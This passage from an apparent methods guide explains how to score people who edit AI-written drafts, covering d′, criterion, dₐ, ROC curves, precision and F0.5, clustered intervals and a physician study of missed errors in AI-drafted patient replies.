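All these figures include the 162 words that the students inserted, which match no unit in the draft. Koponen and Salmi judged 84% of the insertions necessary. If all the necessary ones succeeded, leaving out the insertions would lower the hit rate to about 0.81 and d′ to about 2.8.

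### Separating detection from repair

Because an editor has to correct errors as well as find them, each rate in the main score is a product of two others:

hit rate = share of wrong units changed × share of those changes that succeed = 0.917 × 0.950 = 0.871

false-alarm rate = share of right units changed × share of those changes that do damage = 0.213 × 0.133 = 0.028

Suppose an editor can't tell wrong words from right ones and rewrites every word, with the students' rates of success and damage. This editor would have a hit rate of 0.950, a false-alarm rate of 0.133 and a d′ of 2.75, not far below the students' 3.04. This is an extreme case, because the students' rates probably wouldn't hold for the words they left alone. Still, a high d′ in the main score can come from careful rewriting as well as from finding errors. This d′ measures what the editor's actions achieved, so it only loosely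 fits the textbook definition of d′ as the distance between the distributions of suspicion for wrong and right words.

The last row of the table comes closer to measuring detection, since it treats any change as a sign of suspicion. But people also change words that they believe to be right, for reasons of taste, and leave words that they believe to be wrong because they don't know the answer. It is better to ask them:

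1. Before editing, the editor flags every unit that they think is wrong. A flag on a wrong unit is a hit and a flag on a right unit is a false alarm. These give d′ and c for detection alone.
2. The editor then edits the draft. The scorer calculates the share of flagged wrong units that the editor repaired and the share of flagged right units that the editor spoiled.
3. The scorer lists changes to unflagged units separately. Many will be matters of taste, but some will be accidental repairs or damage.

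For example, one editor of the bridge briefing might flag all four wrong claims and repair three. Another might flag only three and repair all of them. Both have a hit rate of 0.75, but the first needs a better source to check against and the second needs to read more carefully.

Asking editors to flag errors will probably make them look harder than they would at work. To check for this, an experimenter can ask half of the editors to flag errors and let the other half edit as usual, then compare the two groups' main scores. If the flagging group repairs many more errors, its detection score is too high to represent ordinary editing.

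### Small counts

An editor who repairs all four errors in the briefing has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. z is also infinite, but negative, for a false-alarm rate of 0, which is common when editors are careful. The usual remedies replace such rates with slightly less extreme ones.

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong units and right units. For the bridge editor, H becomes 3.5/5 = 0.70 and F becomes 1.5/17 = 0.088. d′ falls from 2.21 to 1.88, while c barely changes, from 0.43 to 0.41. Koponen and Salmi's students have hundreds of units, so the same correction lowers their d′ only from 3.04 to 3.03.

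The main alternative changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of units used to calculate the rate. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) compared the two corrections by simulating observers with a known true d′. He ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of true d′, criterion and number of trials, which ranged from 20 to 400.

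The log-linear correction was more accurate overall and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the average estimates were 2.98 for the log-linear correction and 3.12 for the 1/(2N) rule. The errors grew when the simulated observer was very ready to say yes. With a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average of 0.56.

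Supporters of the log-linear correction recommend applying it to every editor, even those without extreme rates, and this seems right for drafts. Otherwise an editor with no false alarms would get a corrected score and an editor with one would not. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, includes the correction in its formulas for the hit and false-alarm rates.

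No correction to d′ makes up for having too few units. A perfect editor of the briefing, with four repairs out of four and no damage, gets a corrected d′ of 3.17. A perfect editor of a draft twice as long, with eight errors and 32 right claims, gets 3.76. The second editor has given more evidence of skill, but the difference in scores doesn't show which editor is better. A single edit can also change the score a great deal. If the bridge editor had repaired two errors instead of three, the corrected d′ would have been 1.35 instead of 1.88. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found in simulations that the number of trials, the sample size and the difficulty of the task can also distort d′.

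The correction therefore lets us calculate a score for one short draft, but that score is unreliable. Comparing editors requires counts from many drafts.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

Flags show which units an editor suspected but not how strongly. If the editor rates each unit instead, the scorer can see what would have happened with a stricter or a looser cut-off. Suppose the bridge editor had rated the twenty claims before changing anything:

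| Rating | Wrong claims | Right claims | H if the editor flags this rating and above | F if the editor flags this rating and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probably wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Probably right | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Surely right | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting H against F for each row gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The points for an editor who can't tell wrong claims from right ones fall along the diagonal, where H equals F. A good editor's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner.

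The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes sensitivity across all the cut-offs in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim got a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Pairing each of the 4 wrong claims with each of the 16 right ones gives 64 pairs. The two wrong claims rated "surely wrong" had the more suspicious rating in all 32 of their pairs. The third had it in 15 and tied in one, and the fourth had it in 11 and tied in four. The AUC is therefore 60.5/64, or 0.945.

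Stanislaw and Todorov's formula estimates the area from d′ alone, as the normal probability below d′/√2. For a d′ of 2.21 it gives 0.94, nearly the same as the estimate from the ratings. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because there are so few claims.

An area of 0.5 means the ratings are useless, and an area below 0.5 means they tend to rank items in the wrong order. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), language models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. The smallest of four commercial models had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. A general preference for the answer "human" can't explain this, because it would affect all messages alike. The model must have tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. An editor who checks a draft against an outdated handbook could produce the same result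 by distrusting correct claims and accepting wrong ones.

Rating every claim takes time and may change how an editor works. For most purposes, a four-point scale on a sample of drafts is enough. If the scale includes "not sure", the scorer should decide in advance how to count those answers. The study of AI teammates excluded them when calculating d′ and reported them separately.

### When d′ misleads

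d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong units as among right ones. There is reason to doubt this for drafts. Most right claims look ordinary, while wrong ones range from the absurd to the perfectly plausible, so the curve for wrong claims is probably wider.

If the signal and noise curves differ in width, d′ changes with the criterion even when the editor's ability stays the same. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example in which the signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve. The same observer gets a d′ of 1.33 with a cautious criterion and 0.67 with a lenient one.

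A related measure, dₐ, allows for the difference in width:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Here s is the width of the curve for right units divided by the width of the curve for wrong units. The scorer estimates s by plotting z(H) against z(F) for each cut-off and measuring the slope of the line through the points. If the curves are equally wide, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. The observer in the example has a dₐ of 1.18 with either criterion.

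The two editors with opposite criteria both have a d′ of 2.21. But if suspicion varies 1.5 times as much among wrong claims as among correct ones, the cautious editor's dₐ is 2.00 and the lenient editor's is 2.33, so the lenient editor is better at finding errors.

Miyoshi and colleagues also analysed 11 datasets from experiments in which people reported whether they saw a faint pattern or letter. The average d′ was 1.85, while the average dₐ was 1.43 with the widths estimated from confidence ratings and 1.36 with the widths estimated from response times. d′ exaggerated sensitivity most for cautious observers. Editing is a different task, so these figures may not carry over, but d′ is most likely to be too high for careful editors with few false alarms.

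Comparing groups by d′ can produce false differences in sensitivity when the widths are unequal. *Stop using d′ and start using da* (Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein) reports simulations in which participants had the same sensitivity in two conditions and differed only in their criterion. A valid test should find a false difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time. With unequal widths, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d′ gave a false difference in nearly every experiment. More data made the problem worse because it made a spurious difference easier to detect.

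In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) report similar trouble with the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and with the AUC calculated by joining the points with straight lines. The average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate has the same weakness as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, because it is a rescaled version of it. They found that dₐ did well in almost all circumstances.

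Estimating s takes several usable cut-offs. The ratings in the table above give only one point where neither rate is 0 or 1, which isn't enough to fit a line. A scorer with ratings from many drafts can instead calculate d′ at each cut-off, a simpler check similar to one in *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills*. If the values are about equal, the assumption holds well enough. If they fall steadily as the cut-off becomes looser, dₐ is the better measure.

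Without ratings, comparing d′ between editors is fairly safe if their values of c are similar. If c differs a lot, a modest difference in d′ may come from the difference in criterion alone.

### Precision, recall, F0.5 and the Matthews correlation

Researchers in machine learning and grammar correction usually report recall and precision, which they calculate from the same four counts. Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of positive responses that were correct. In the main score, precision is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, so the bridge editor has a precision of 3/4. If every change counts as a positive response, precision is 3/8, because only three of the eight changes repaired anything. For Koponen and Salmi's students, the two precision values are 0.91 and 0.58.

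F scores combine precision and recall. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) gives the general formula:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. Evaluations of grammar correction commonly use β = 0.5, which favours precision, on the view that a needless or wrong correction is worse than a missed one. The scoring programs usually count every edit that doesn't match a reference correction as a false positive, so harmless edits lower the score. For the bridge editor, F0.5 is 0.75 if only harmful edits count as false alarms and 0.42 if all unnecessary edits do.

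The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √((hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses))

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance. The bridge editor's MCC is (3 × 15 − 1 × 1) / √(4 × 4 × 16 × 16) = 0.69.

These scores depend on the share of units in the draft that are wrong. The next table varies that share and holds the bridge editor's rates at H = 0.75 and F = 0.0625.

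| Share of wrong units | Recall | Precision | F0.5 | MCC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 2.21 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 2.21 |

Precision falls in clean drafts because there are more right units to spoil and fewer errors to repair. An editor who gets a good AI system's drafts will therefore look worse on F0.5 than an equally skilled editor who gets poor ones. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) makes the same objection to comparing F1 scores across data sets. Writers on classification often recommend the MCC when one class is rare. It varies less than F0.5 here, but *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows algebraically that the MCC depends on the share of positives as well as on the two rates.

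F scores ignore correct rejections, which can be an advantage. Scoring the bridge briefing by word instead of by claim raises d′ from 2.21 to 3.24 but the MCC only from 0.69 to 0.74, and F0.5 stays at 0.75. F0.5 is therefore the more stable score for a long program or a text scored word by word, where nobody would think of changing most of the correct units. However, leaving a correct claim alone adds nothing to an editor's F0.5, even if the claim was tempting to change.

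| Score | What it ignores | Affected by the share of wrong units |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | All right units | No |
| Precision | Misses and correct rejections | Yes |
| F0.5 | Correct rejections | Yes |
| MCC | None of the four counts | Yes |
| d′ | The share of wrong units | No |

Of these scores, only d′ separates skill from the tendency to edit, and only when its assumptions hold. According to *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021), the two rates, the share of positives and the total count are enough to rebuild the whole table. A report that gives H, F and the numbers of wrong and right units therefore lets readers calculate whichever score they want.

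### The best criterion for given costs

How readily an editor should change things depends on how many units are wrong and how serious each kind of editing mistake is, so the best criterion isn't always 0.

Suppose the AI's errors in the bridge briefing concern weight limits, while the editor's own slips tend to be wrong dates. A surviving error might then cost ten times as much as a new one. The editor looks at a claim and feels some level of suspicion. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that level is among wrong claims than among right ones. Multiplying it by 4/16, the odds that a claim is wrong before anyone reads it, gives the odds that this particular claim is wrong. Changing the claim is worthwhile if those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The editor should therefore change any claim whose likelihood ratio is above this threshold:

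threshold = (right units / wrong units) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) = (16 / 4) × (1 / 10) = 0.4

It follows from Stanislaw and Todorov's formulas that the natural logarithm of the threshold equals c times d′. The best criterion is therefore:

c = ln(0.4) / 2.21 ≈ −0.41

The bridge editor's c is 0.43, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.6, so this editor changes too little. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the editor's one false alarm and one miss total 11. At the best criterion, an editor with the same d′ would leave an average of 0.26 errors and spoil 3.9 right claims, for a total of 6.5. The final version would contain slightly more wrong claims than the draft, but fewer dangerous ones.

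The best criterion changes a good deal with the circumstances. For an editor with a d′ of 2.21:

| Wrong claims | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | Equal | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 of 20 | Ten times | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 1 of 20 | Equal | 19 | 1.33 |
| 1 of 20 | Ten times | 1.9 | 0.29 |

If each kind of error stays equally harmful, an editor should be more cautious about making changes as the drafts get better. Someone who learned to edit on poor drafts and keeps the same habits on good ones will spoil more correct units than the extra corrections justify. The calculation also requires the share of wrong units, which an editor can only estimate from earlier drafts.

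The main score simplifies the editor's choice. An editor chooses whether to change a claim, not whether to spoil it, and most changes to right units are harmless. A scorer with separate figures for detection and repair can multiply the penalty for a false alarm by the chance that changing a right unit spoils it, and the penalty for a miss by the chance that a repair succeeds. For Koponen and Salmi's students, with equal penalties for the two errors and none for time, the best c for changing words is about −0.41. Their actual value was −0.29, so they would have done better by changing slightly more words. Even a small penalty for the time each edit takes could reverse that.

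Knowing whether the problem lies in d′ or c also helps in choosing a remedy. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, changing the payoffs moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. An editor who finds errors well but changes too little may therefore only need to be told how much harm a missed error can do. An editor with a low d′ needs better sources, more time or more knowledge of the subject. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

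They also describe how radiologists dealt with differences in criterion by going through all the images with a lenient criterion first, as instructed, then re-examining the suspicious ones with a strict one. An editor can do the same by flagging anything doubtful on a first reading and changing a flagged claim only after checking it. The first reading can be as lenient as the harm from a miss warrants, because flagging a correct claim doesn't change it.

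## From unit scores to a measure for the whole draft

A single draft rarely has enough units for a reliable score, so a scorer usually has to combine several drafts. Because the number of errors varies widely between drafts, the method of combining them can affect the combined score more than anything the editor did.

### Pooled and per-draft averages

Suppose an editor works on three drafts of twenty claims each:

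| Draft | Wrong claims | Repaired | Right claims | Spoiled | Hit rate | Wrong claims in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 50 | 2 | 0.70 | 5 |

Pooling the counts from the three drafts gives a hit rate of 7/10, or 0.70. Averaging the drafts' individual hit rates gives 0.29. The share of drafts that end up free of error is zero.

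All three figures are correct, but they suit different uses. The pooled rate is the chance that the editor repaired an error picked at random from all three drafts, so it suits a publisher who will print the texts as one manual. The per-draft average is the share of errors repaired in a typical draft, so it suits letters that go to three different people. The clean share suits texts that a single error would make unusable, such as dosage sheets.

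Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole hospitals to a treatment instead of individual patients. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* defines a cluster average that gives every hospital equal weight, however many patients it has. This average can differ from the average over patients when results depend on hospital size. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, warn that a method for estimating one average may be biased for the other.

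For the hit rate, the "size" of a draft is its number of errors. The editor above did well only on the draft with many errors. Perhaps the first few errors made the editor more alert, or that draft's errors were easier to see. If the editor had the same chance of repairing every error, the two averages would differ only by luck.

The per-draft average hit rate has two practical drawbacks. A draft with one error contributes either 0 or 1, so a few such drafts make the average unstable. A draft with no errors has no hit rate, so the scorer has to leave it out of the average, though it still counts toward the false-alarm rate and the clean share.

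### The chance that a draft ends clean

Let H be the chance that the editor repairs any given wrong unit and F the chance that the editor spoils any given right one. A draft with k wrong units and m right units ends clean only if the editor repairs all k and spoils none of the m. If each unit's outcome is independent of the others, the chances multiply:

P(clean) = H^k × (1 − F)^m

Suppose an editor with H = 0.9 and F = 0.01 corrects a draft with 5 wrong units and 95 right ones. The chance of repairing all five errors is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The chance of leaving all 95 right units intact is 0.99⁹⁵, or 0.38. Their product is about 0.23, so more than three out of four such drafts contain at least one error after editing.

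If this editor never spoiled a right unit, the chance of a faultless text would rise to 0.59, whereas repairing every error would raise it only to 0.38. Even if all 100 units were right to begin with, the chance that they would all still be right after the edit would be only 0.37. The formula also leaves out omissions and any false statements the editor adds, so the true chance of a faultless text is lower still.

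Independence is a strong assumption, even after the scorer has grouped units that stand or fall together. Three departures from it, each with the same average H of 0.9, change the result in different ways:

- Differences between drafts raise the chance. If the editor repairs everything in nine drafts out of ten and nothing in the tenth, the chance of repairing all five errors is 0.9 instead of 0.59.
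- Differences between the errors in a draft lower it. If every draft has four errors that the editor always repairs and one that the editor repairs half the time, the chance is 0.5.
- A link between repair and damage can also lower it. Suppose the editor works heavily on half the drafts (H = 1, F = 0.015) and lightly on the rest (H = 0.8, F = 0.005). The average F is still 0.01, but the chance of a clean draft is 0.22, slightly below the 0.23 for independent units.

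Counting the clean drafts is therefore better than predicting their number. The formula is still useful for planning and as a check. If many more drafts are clean than it predicts, the editor's mistakes are probably concentrated in a few drafts.

### Net errors removed

Net errors removed is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms. For the three drafts it is 6, 0 and −1, for a total of 5. An untouched draft scores 0, so a positive score means that editing made the existing text more accurate, and a negative score, as in the third draft, means that editing made it less accurate.

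On average, an editor reduces the number of errors in a draft by kH − mF, where k is the number of wrong units and m is the number of right ones. With H = 0.9 and F = 0.01, an editor working on a 100-unit draft with 5 errors removes 4.5 and introduces 0.95, for a net reduction of 3.55. If the draft had only one error, the same editor would make it slightly worse on average, because 0.9 − 0.99 is negative. The editor breaks even when the draft has one wrong unit for every 90 right ones.

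To find out whether using AI was a good idea, the scorer has to compare the edited drafts with texts that people wrote without it, not just with the untouched drafts. Unaided work has no AI draft to correct, so it has no hits or false alarms, and the comparison has to rest on errors in the finished texts. In the example, the drafts averaged 3.3 wrong claims and the final versions 1.7, so the editing helped. But if people writing the same briefings from scratch averaged 1.2, the AI and the editor together did worse than a person alone.

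A fair comparison assigns the tasks at random and has the same judges score both groups against the same checklist of required content. Without the checklist, a person who writes half as much will seem twice as accurate. The scorer should also record how long each text took, since a slightly worse text may be preferable if it took a quarter of the time.

Experiments on AI drafts don't always include a group that works without AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, and deliberately left out such a group so that everyone would judge the same material. That was sensible for their aim of comparing methods of review, but it can't show whether the AI was worth using.

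### Why d′ for one draft is unstable

The bridge editor repaired three errors out of four. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a proportion based on so few items. The paper is about testing language models, but the same arithmetic applies to editors. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 4 runs from 0.30 to 0.95. The more familiar interval, the proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.33 to 1.17, though a proportion can't exceed 1. For an editor who repaired all four errors, the familiar interval would have zero width, which wrongly implies that four repairs are enough to know the editor's repair rate exactly.

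Many drafts provide even less evidence. Three of Ghosh and colleagues' five tasks contained exactly one planted error, and the other two had none. With one error, a person's hit rate for the draft can only be 0 or 1.

The usual correction for small counts makes d′ finite in such cases but not meaningful. In the second of the three drafts, the editor didn't repair the one error or spoil any correct units. The log-linear correction gives a hit rate of 0.5/2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/20, so d′ is 1.29. Someone who never opened the file would get the same score. Repairing the error would have raised it to 2.63.

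Pooling the counts from many drafts gives steadier estimates but can bias them. Suppose an editor always has a d′ of 2.21 but corrects half the drafts cautiously (H = 0.75, F = 0.0625) and the other half freely (H = 0.94, F = 0.25). If the two halves have equal numbers of units, the pooled rates are 0.84 and 0.16, which give a d′ of only 2.02. Scoring more drafts doesn't remove this bias. Pooling can also distort the estimated width of the signal curve, as *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution* (Morey, Pratte and Rouder, 2008) shows for memory experiments that combine people or items.

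### Estimating d′ and c with a probit regression

A regression on the individual units can use every draft without treating them all as alike. Lawrence DeCarlo described the connection between signal detection theory and this family of regressions in 1998, and *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a practical introduction.

Each row of the data is one unit as one editor handled it. The outcome y is 1 if the editing reversed the unit's correctness, which means a hit or a false alarm, and 0 otherwise. The predictor x is +½ for a unit that was wrong in the draft and −½ for one that was right. The model is:

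P(y = 1) = Φ(β₀ + β₁x)

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. The model therefore gives z(H) = β₀ + β₁/2 for wrong units and z(F) = β₀ − β₁/2 for right units. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives β₁ = z(H) − z(F), which is d′. Averaging the two gives β₀ = (z(H) + z(F))/2, which is −c. For the bridge editor, β₁ is 2.21 and β₀ is −0.43.

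So far the regression estimates the same quantity as the hand calculation, but it adds a margin of error. The tutorial fits it to 300 answers that one person gave in a memory test. The estimated d′ is 1.38, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.68, and the hand calculation gives 1.37. Estimating an editor's d′ even that precisely would take a good many twenty-claim drafts, particularly since few of the claims would be wrong.

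The larger gain comes from letting editors, drafts and units differ:

P(y = 1) = Φ(β₀ + a + b + g + (β₁ + A + B)x)

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Everyone | Minus the criterion of a typical editor on a typical draft |
| β₁ | Everyone | The d′ of a typical editor on a typical draft |
| a | Editor | If positive, the editor has a lower criterion than most |
| A | Editor | If positive, the editor separates wrong units from right ones better than most |
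| b | Draft | If positive, editors have a lower criterion on this draft |
| B | Draft | If positive, wrong and right units are easier to separate in this draft |
| g | Unit | If positive, a wrong unit is easy to repair, or a right unit is easy to spoil |

The model treats the values of each varying term as draws from a normal distribution around zero and estimates how widely they spread. It also allows a and A to be correlated, and likewise b and B. A unit has no second term to multiply x, because it was either wrong or right in the draft and x never changes for it. In the notation of brms, a package for the statistics program R, the formula would be:

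`reversed ~ x + (x | editor) + (x | draft) + (1 | unit)`

The tutorial works through a version of the model that varies only by participant, using 48 people who took the memory test. Their typical d′ was 1.17, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.42 between people. The standard deviation of the 48 hand-calculated values was slightly larger, at 0.44, because it includes chance variation within each person's answers. The model pulls individual estimates towards the average and moves the most extreme ones furthest, so an editor with a perfect record on one short draft would get a high but believable d′.

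An editor who has done very little work will look average mainly because of this pull, so anyone judging that editor should look at the interval as well as the estimate.

If every editor gets different drafts, a low score may mean a weak editor or hard drafts, and the model can separate the two only by assuming that the drafts were assigned fairly. Having several editors work on the same drafts solves this problem, and it is also the only way to learn much about individual units.

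The model's d′ isn't comparable with one calculated from counts. β₁ describes a unit of typical difficulty, whereas pooled counts mix easy and hard units, which lowers d′. If g has a standard deviation of s and nothing else varies, the pooled counts give β₁/√(1 + s²). With s = 1, a β₁ of 3 would appear as a d′ of 2.12. A report should therefore include the model's predicted hit and false-alarm rates, which readers can compare with other studies.

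### Intervals by draft and by editor

Suppose five editors handle 200 wrong units each and repair 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 60% of them. The overall hit rate is 0.80. Treating the 1,000 units as independent gives a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval from about 0.78 to 0.82.

That interval is far too narrow for any claim about editors in general. Another 200 units from the first editor would improve the estimate for that editor but add almost nothing to a prediction about the next person hired. Calculating from the five editors' rates instead gives a standard error of 0.065. With the larger multiplier that such a small group needs, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98. For estimating how well editors do on average, these 1,000 units carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

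Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs in the same cluster)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of units, sᵢ the score of one unit (1 for a repair, 0 for a miss) and s̄ the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If units in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as one observation. Miller calculated both kinds of error for language models on tests that group related questions. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for one reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.10 times for another. He advises researchers to report the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

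Resampling gives an interval for any score, including the per-draft average and the share of clean drafts:

1. Draw editors at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the study.
2. Take all the units of each editor drawn, and count them twice if the editor came up twice.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

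Resampling drafts instead of editors gives a different interval. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on how the researcher sampled the data or designed the experiment, not simply on whether results within a group are correlated. A company that wants to know how its five permanent editors will do on future drafts should resample drafts, while a researcher who wants to generalise to other editors should resample editors. In an experiment that assigns each editor to one of two tools, the editor is the natural cluster, even if each one handles fifty drafts.

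Five editors are too few for resampling to work well, because the first step can produce only 126 different sets of editors. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that resampling intervals, the usual normal intervals and Miller's clustered version are all unreliable for small samples. Even with 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For clustered data they favour Bayesian methods, which can let the success rate vary from cluster to cluster, as the probit model above does. With five editors, printing all five rates may be more informative than any interval.

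*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) provides a worked case, although its reviewers were language models rather than people. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and had two models review each paper repeatedly under twelve conditions, producing about 10,400 verdicts on whether a review had caught an error. An instruction to check the text for contradictions raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The analysis clusters the verdicts by error, so repeated reviews don't count as new errors. It doesn't account for the possibility that errors in the same paper may be similarly easy or hard to catch. Clustering by paper would, but it would leave 55 clusters instead of 145.

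Comparing two editors is easier if they edited the same drafts. The scorer can take the difference between them on each unit and calculate the interval from those differences, still clustered by draft. Miller recommends this pairing for comparing models. If the two editors' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference by about 30%.

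### Drafts that went out unread

Suppose two editors each receive ten drafts with five errors apiece. The first has a 70% chance of repairing each error. The second repairs every error in seven drafts and sends the other three without reading them. Neither introduces any new errors. Both have a pooled hit rate and an average per-draft hit rate of about 0.70, and both remove about 35 errors net.

Readers get very different drafts from the two editors. About 17% of the first editor's drafts have no errors left (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and most of the rest have one or two. For the second editor, 70% of drafts have no errors left and 30% still have all five. A manager who sees only the averages might send both editors on a course in spotting errors, which the second doesn't need.

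The simplest remedy is to list the number of repairs in each draft. An editor who repairs 70% of errors would miss every error in a five-error draft only about once in 400 drafts, so three such misses in ten drafts are strong evidence that the editor wasn't reading them. Drafts with few errors give much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the editor missed the only error in two of the three drafts, which would happen 9% of the time with a constant hit rate of 0.70.

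With enough drafts, the scorer can estimate the share that went unread, u, from drafts with the same number of errors:

share of drafts with no repairs = u + (1 − u) × (1 − H)^k

Here H is the hit rate for the drafts the editor read. To represent this behaviour, the probit model needs an extra term for each combination of editor and draft. Even then it fits badly, because it assumes that attention varies smoothly around an average rather than switching on and off.

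A log showing that a 2,000-word draft was open for eight seconds would be better evidence of neglect than a lack of changes. An experimenter can also plant one glaring error in every draft to test attention and leave that error out of the main score.

### What to report

The table below lists the minimum information a reader needs to recalculate the main results. The example column uses the three drafts from the start of the section and adds invented details where the earlier description had none.

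| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Claims, divided before anyone opened the edited versions |
| Reference rule | Two judges checked each claim against city records, and a third settled disputes |
| Size | 1 editor, 3 drafts, 60 claims |
| Four counts | 7 hits, 3 misses, 2 false alarms, 48 correct rejections |
| Harmless edits | 9 of the 48 correct rejections |
| Failed repairs | 1 of the 3 misses |
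| Omissions | 1 filled out of 2 found |
| False additions | None |
| Hit rate | 0.70 pooled, 0.29 per draft |
| False-alarm rate | 0.040 pooled, 0.045 per draft |
| Clean drafts | 0 of 3 |
| Net errors removed | 5 in total (6, 0 and −1) |
| Interval | None, because one editor and three drafts are too few |

With more data, the scorer should give the interval in the last row and state whether drafts or editors were resampled. A spreadsheet with the four counts for every draft is even better, because readers can calculate both averages from it and see whether one draft accounts for most of the repairs. If some errors matter far more than others, the scorer can choose severity weights before scoring starts and report a weighted total beside the unweighted counts.

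## What studies of people checking AI drafts report

No study of people checking AI drafts seems to report everything in that list. Researchers usually count the errors people missed or the amount of text they changed, and rarely report what people did to the parts that were already right. In the studies below that give a rate, people caught from about a quarter to nearly half of the errors, but much of that range may come from differences in how the researchers counted.

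### Physicians replying to patients

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area took part in a simulation with 18 patient messages. Each came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists significant errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

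In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians each missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, for a hit rate of about 0.33. Only one physician addressed all four errors.

Medical Economics also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. If two thirds missed the error and about 40% changed nothing, roughly a quarter edited the reply but left the error in. That quarter would have been counted as careful reviewers if the study had measured only whether people changed the draft.

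The unit here is the whole draft, which works fairly well for the hit rate because each faulty draft had one main problem.

Neither summary reports how many of the 14 sound drafts the physicians spoiled, so their false-alarm rate and d′ can't be determined. A false-alarm rate of 1% would give a d′ of about 1.9, and a rate of 10% would give 0.85.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have grown less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. As with the factory inspectors, that could be a drop in sensitivity or a change in the criterion, and we can't tell which from the hit rate without the missing rate.

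Counting correct replies would have hidden most of the physicians' failure to catch errors. A physician who had the average hit rate and introduced no errors into correct drafts would send 85% correct replies, and one who sent all 18 drafts unread would send 78%.

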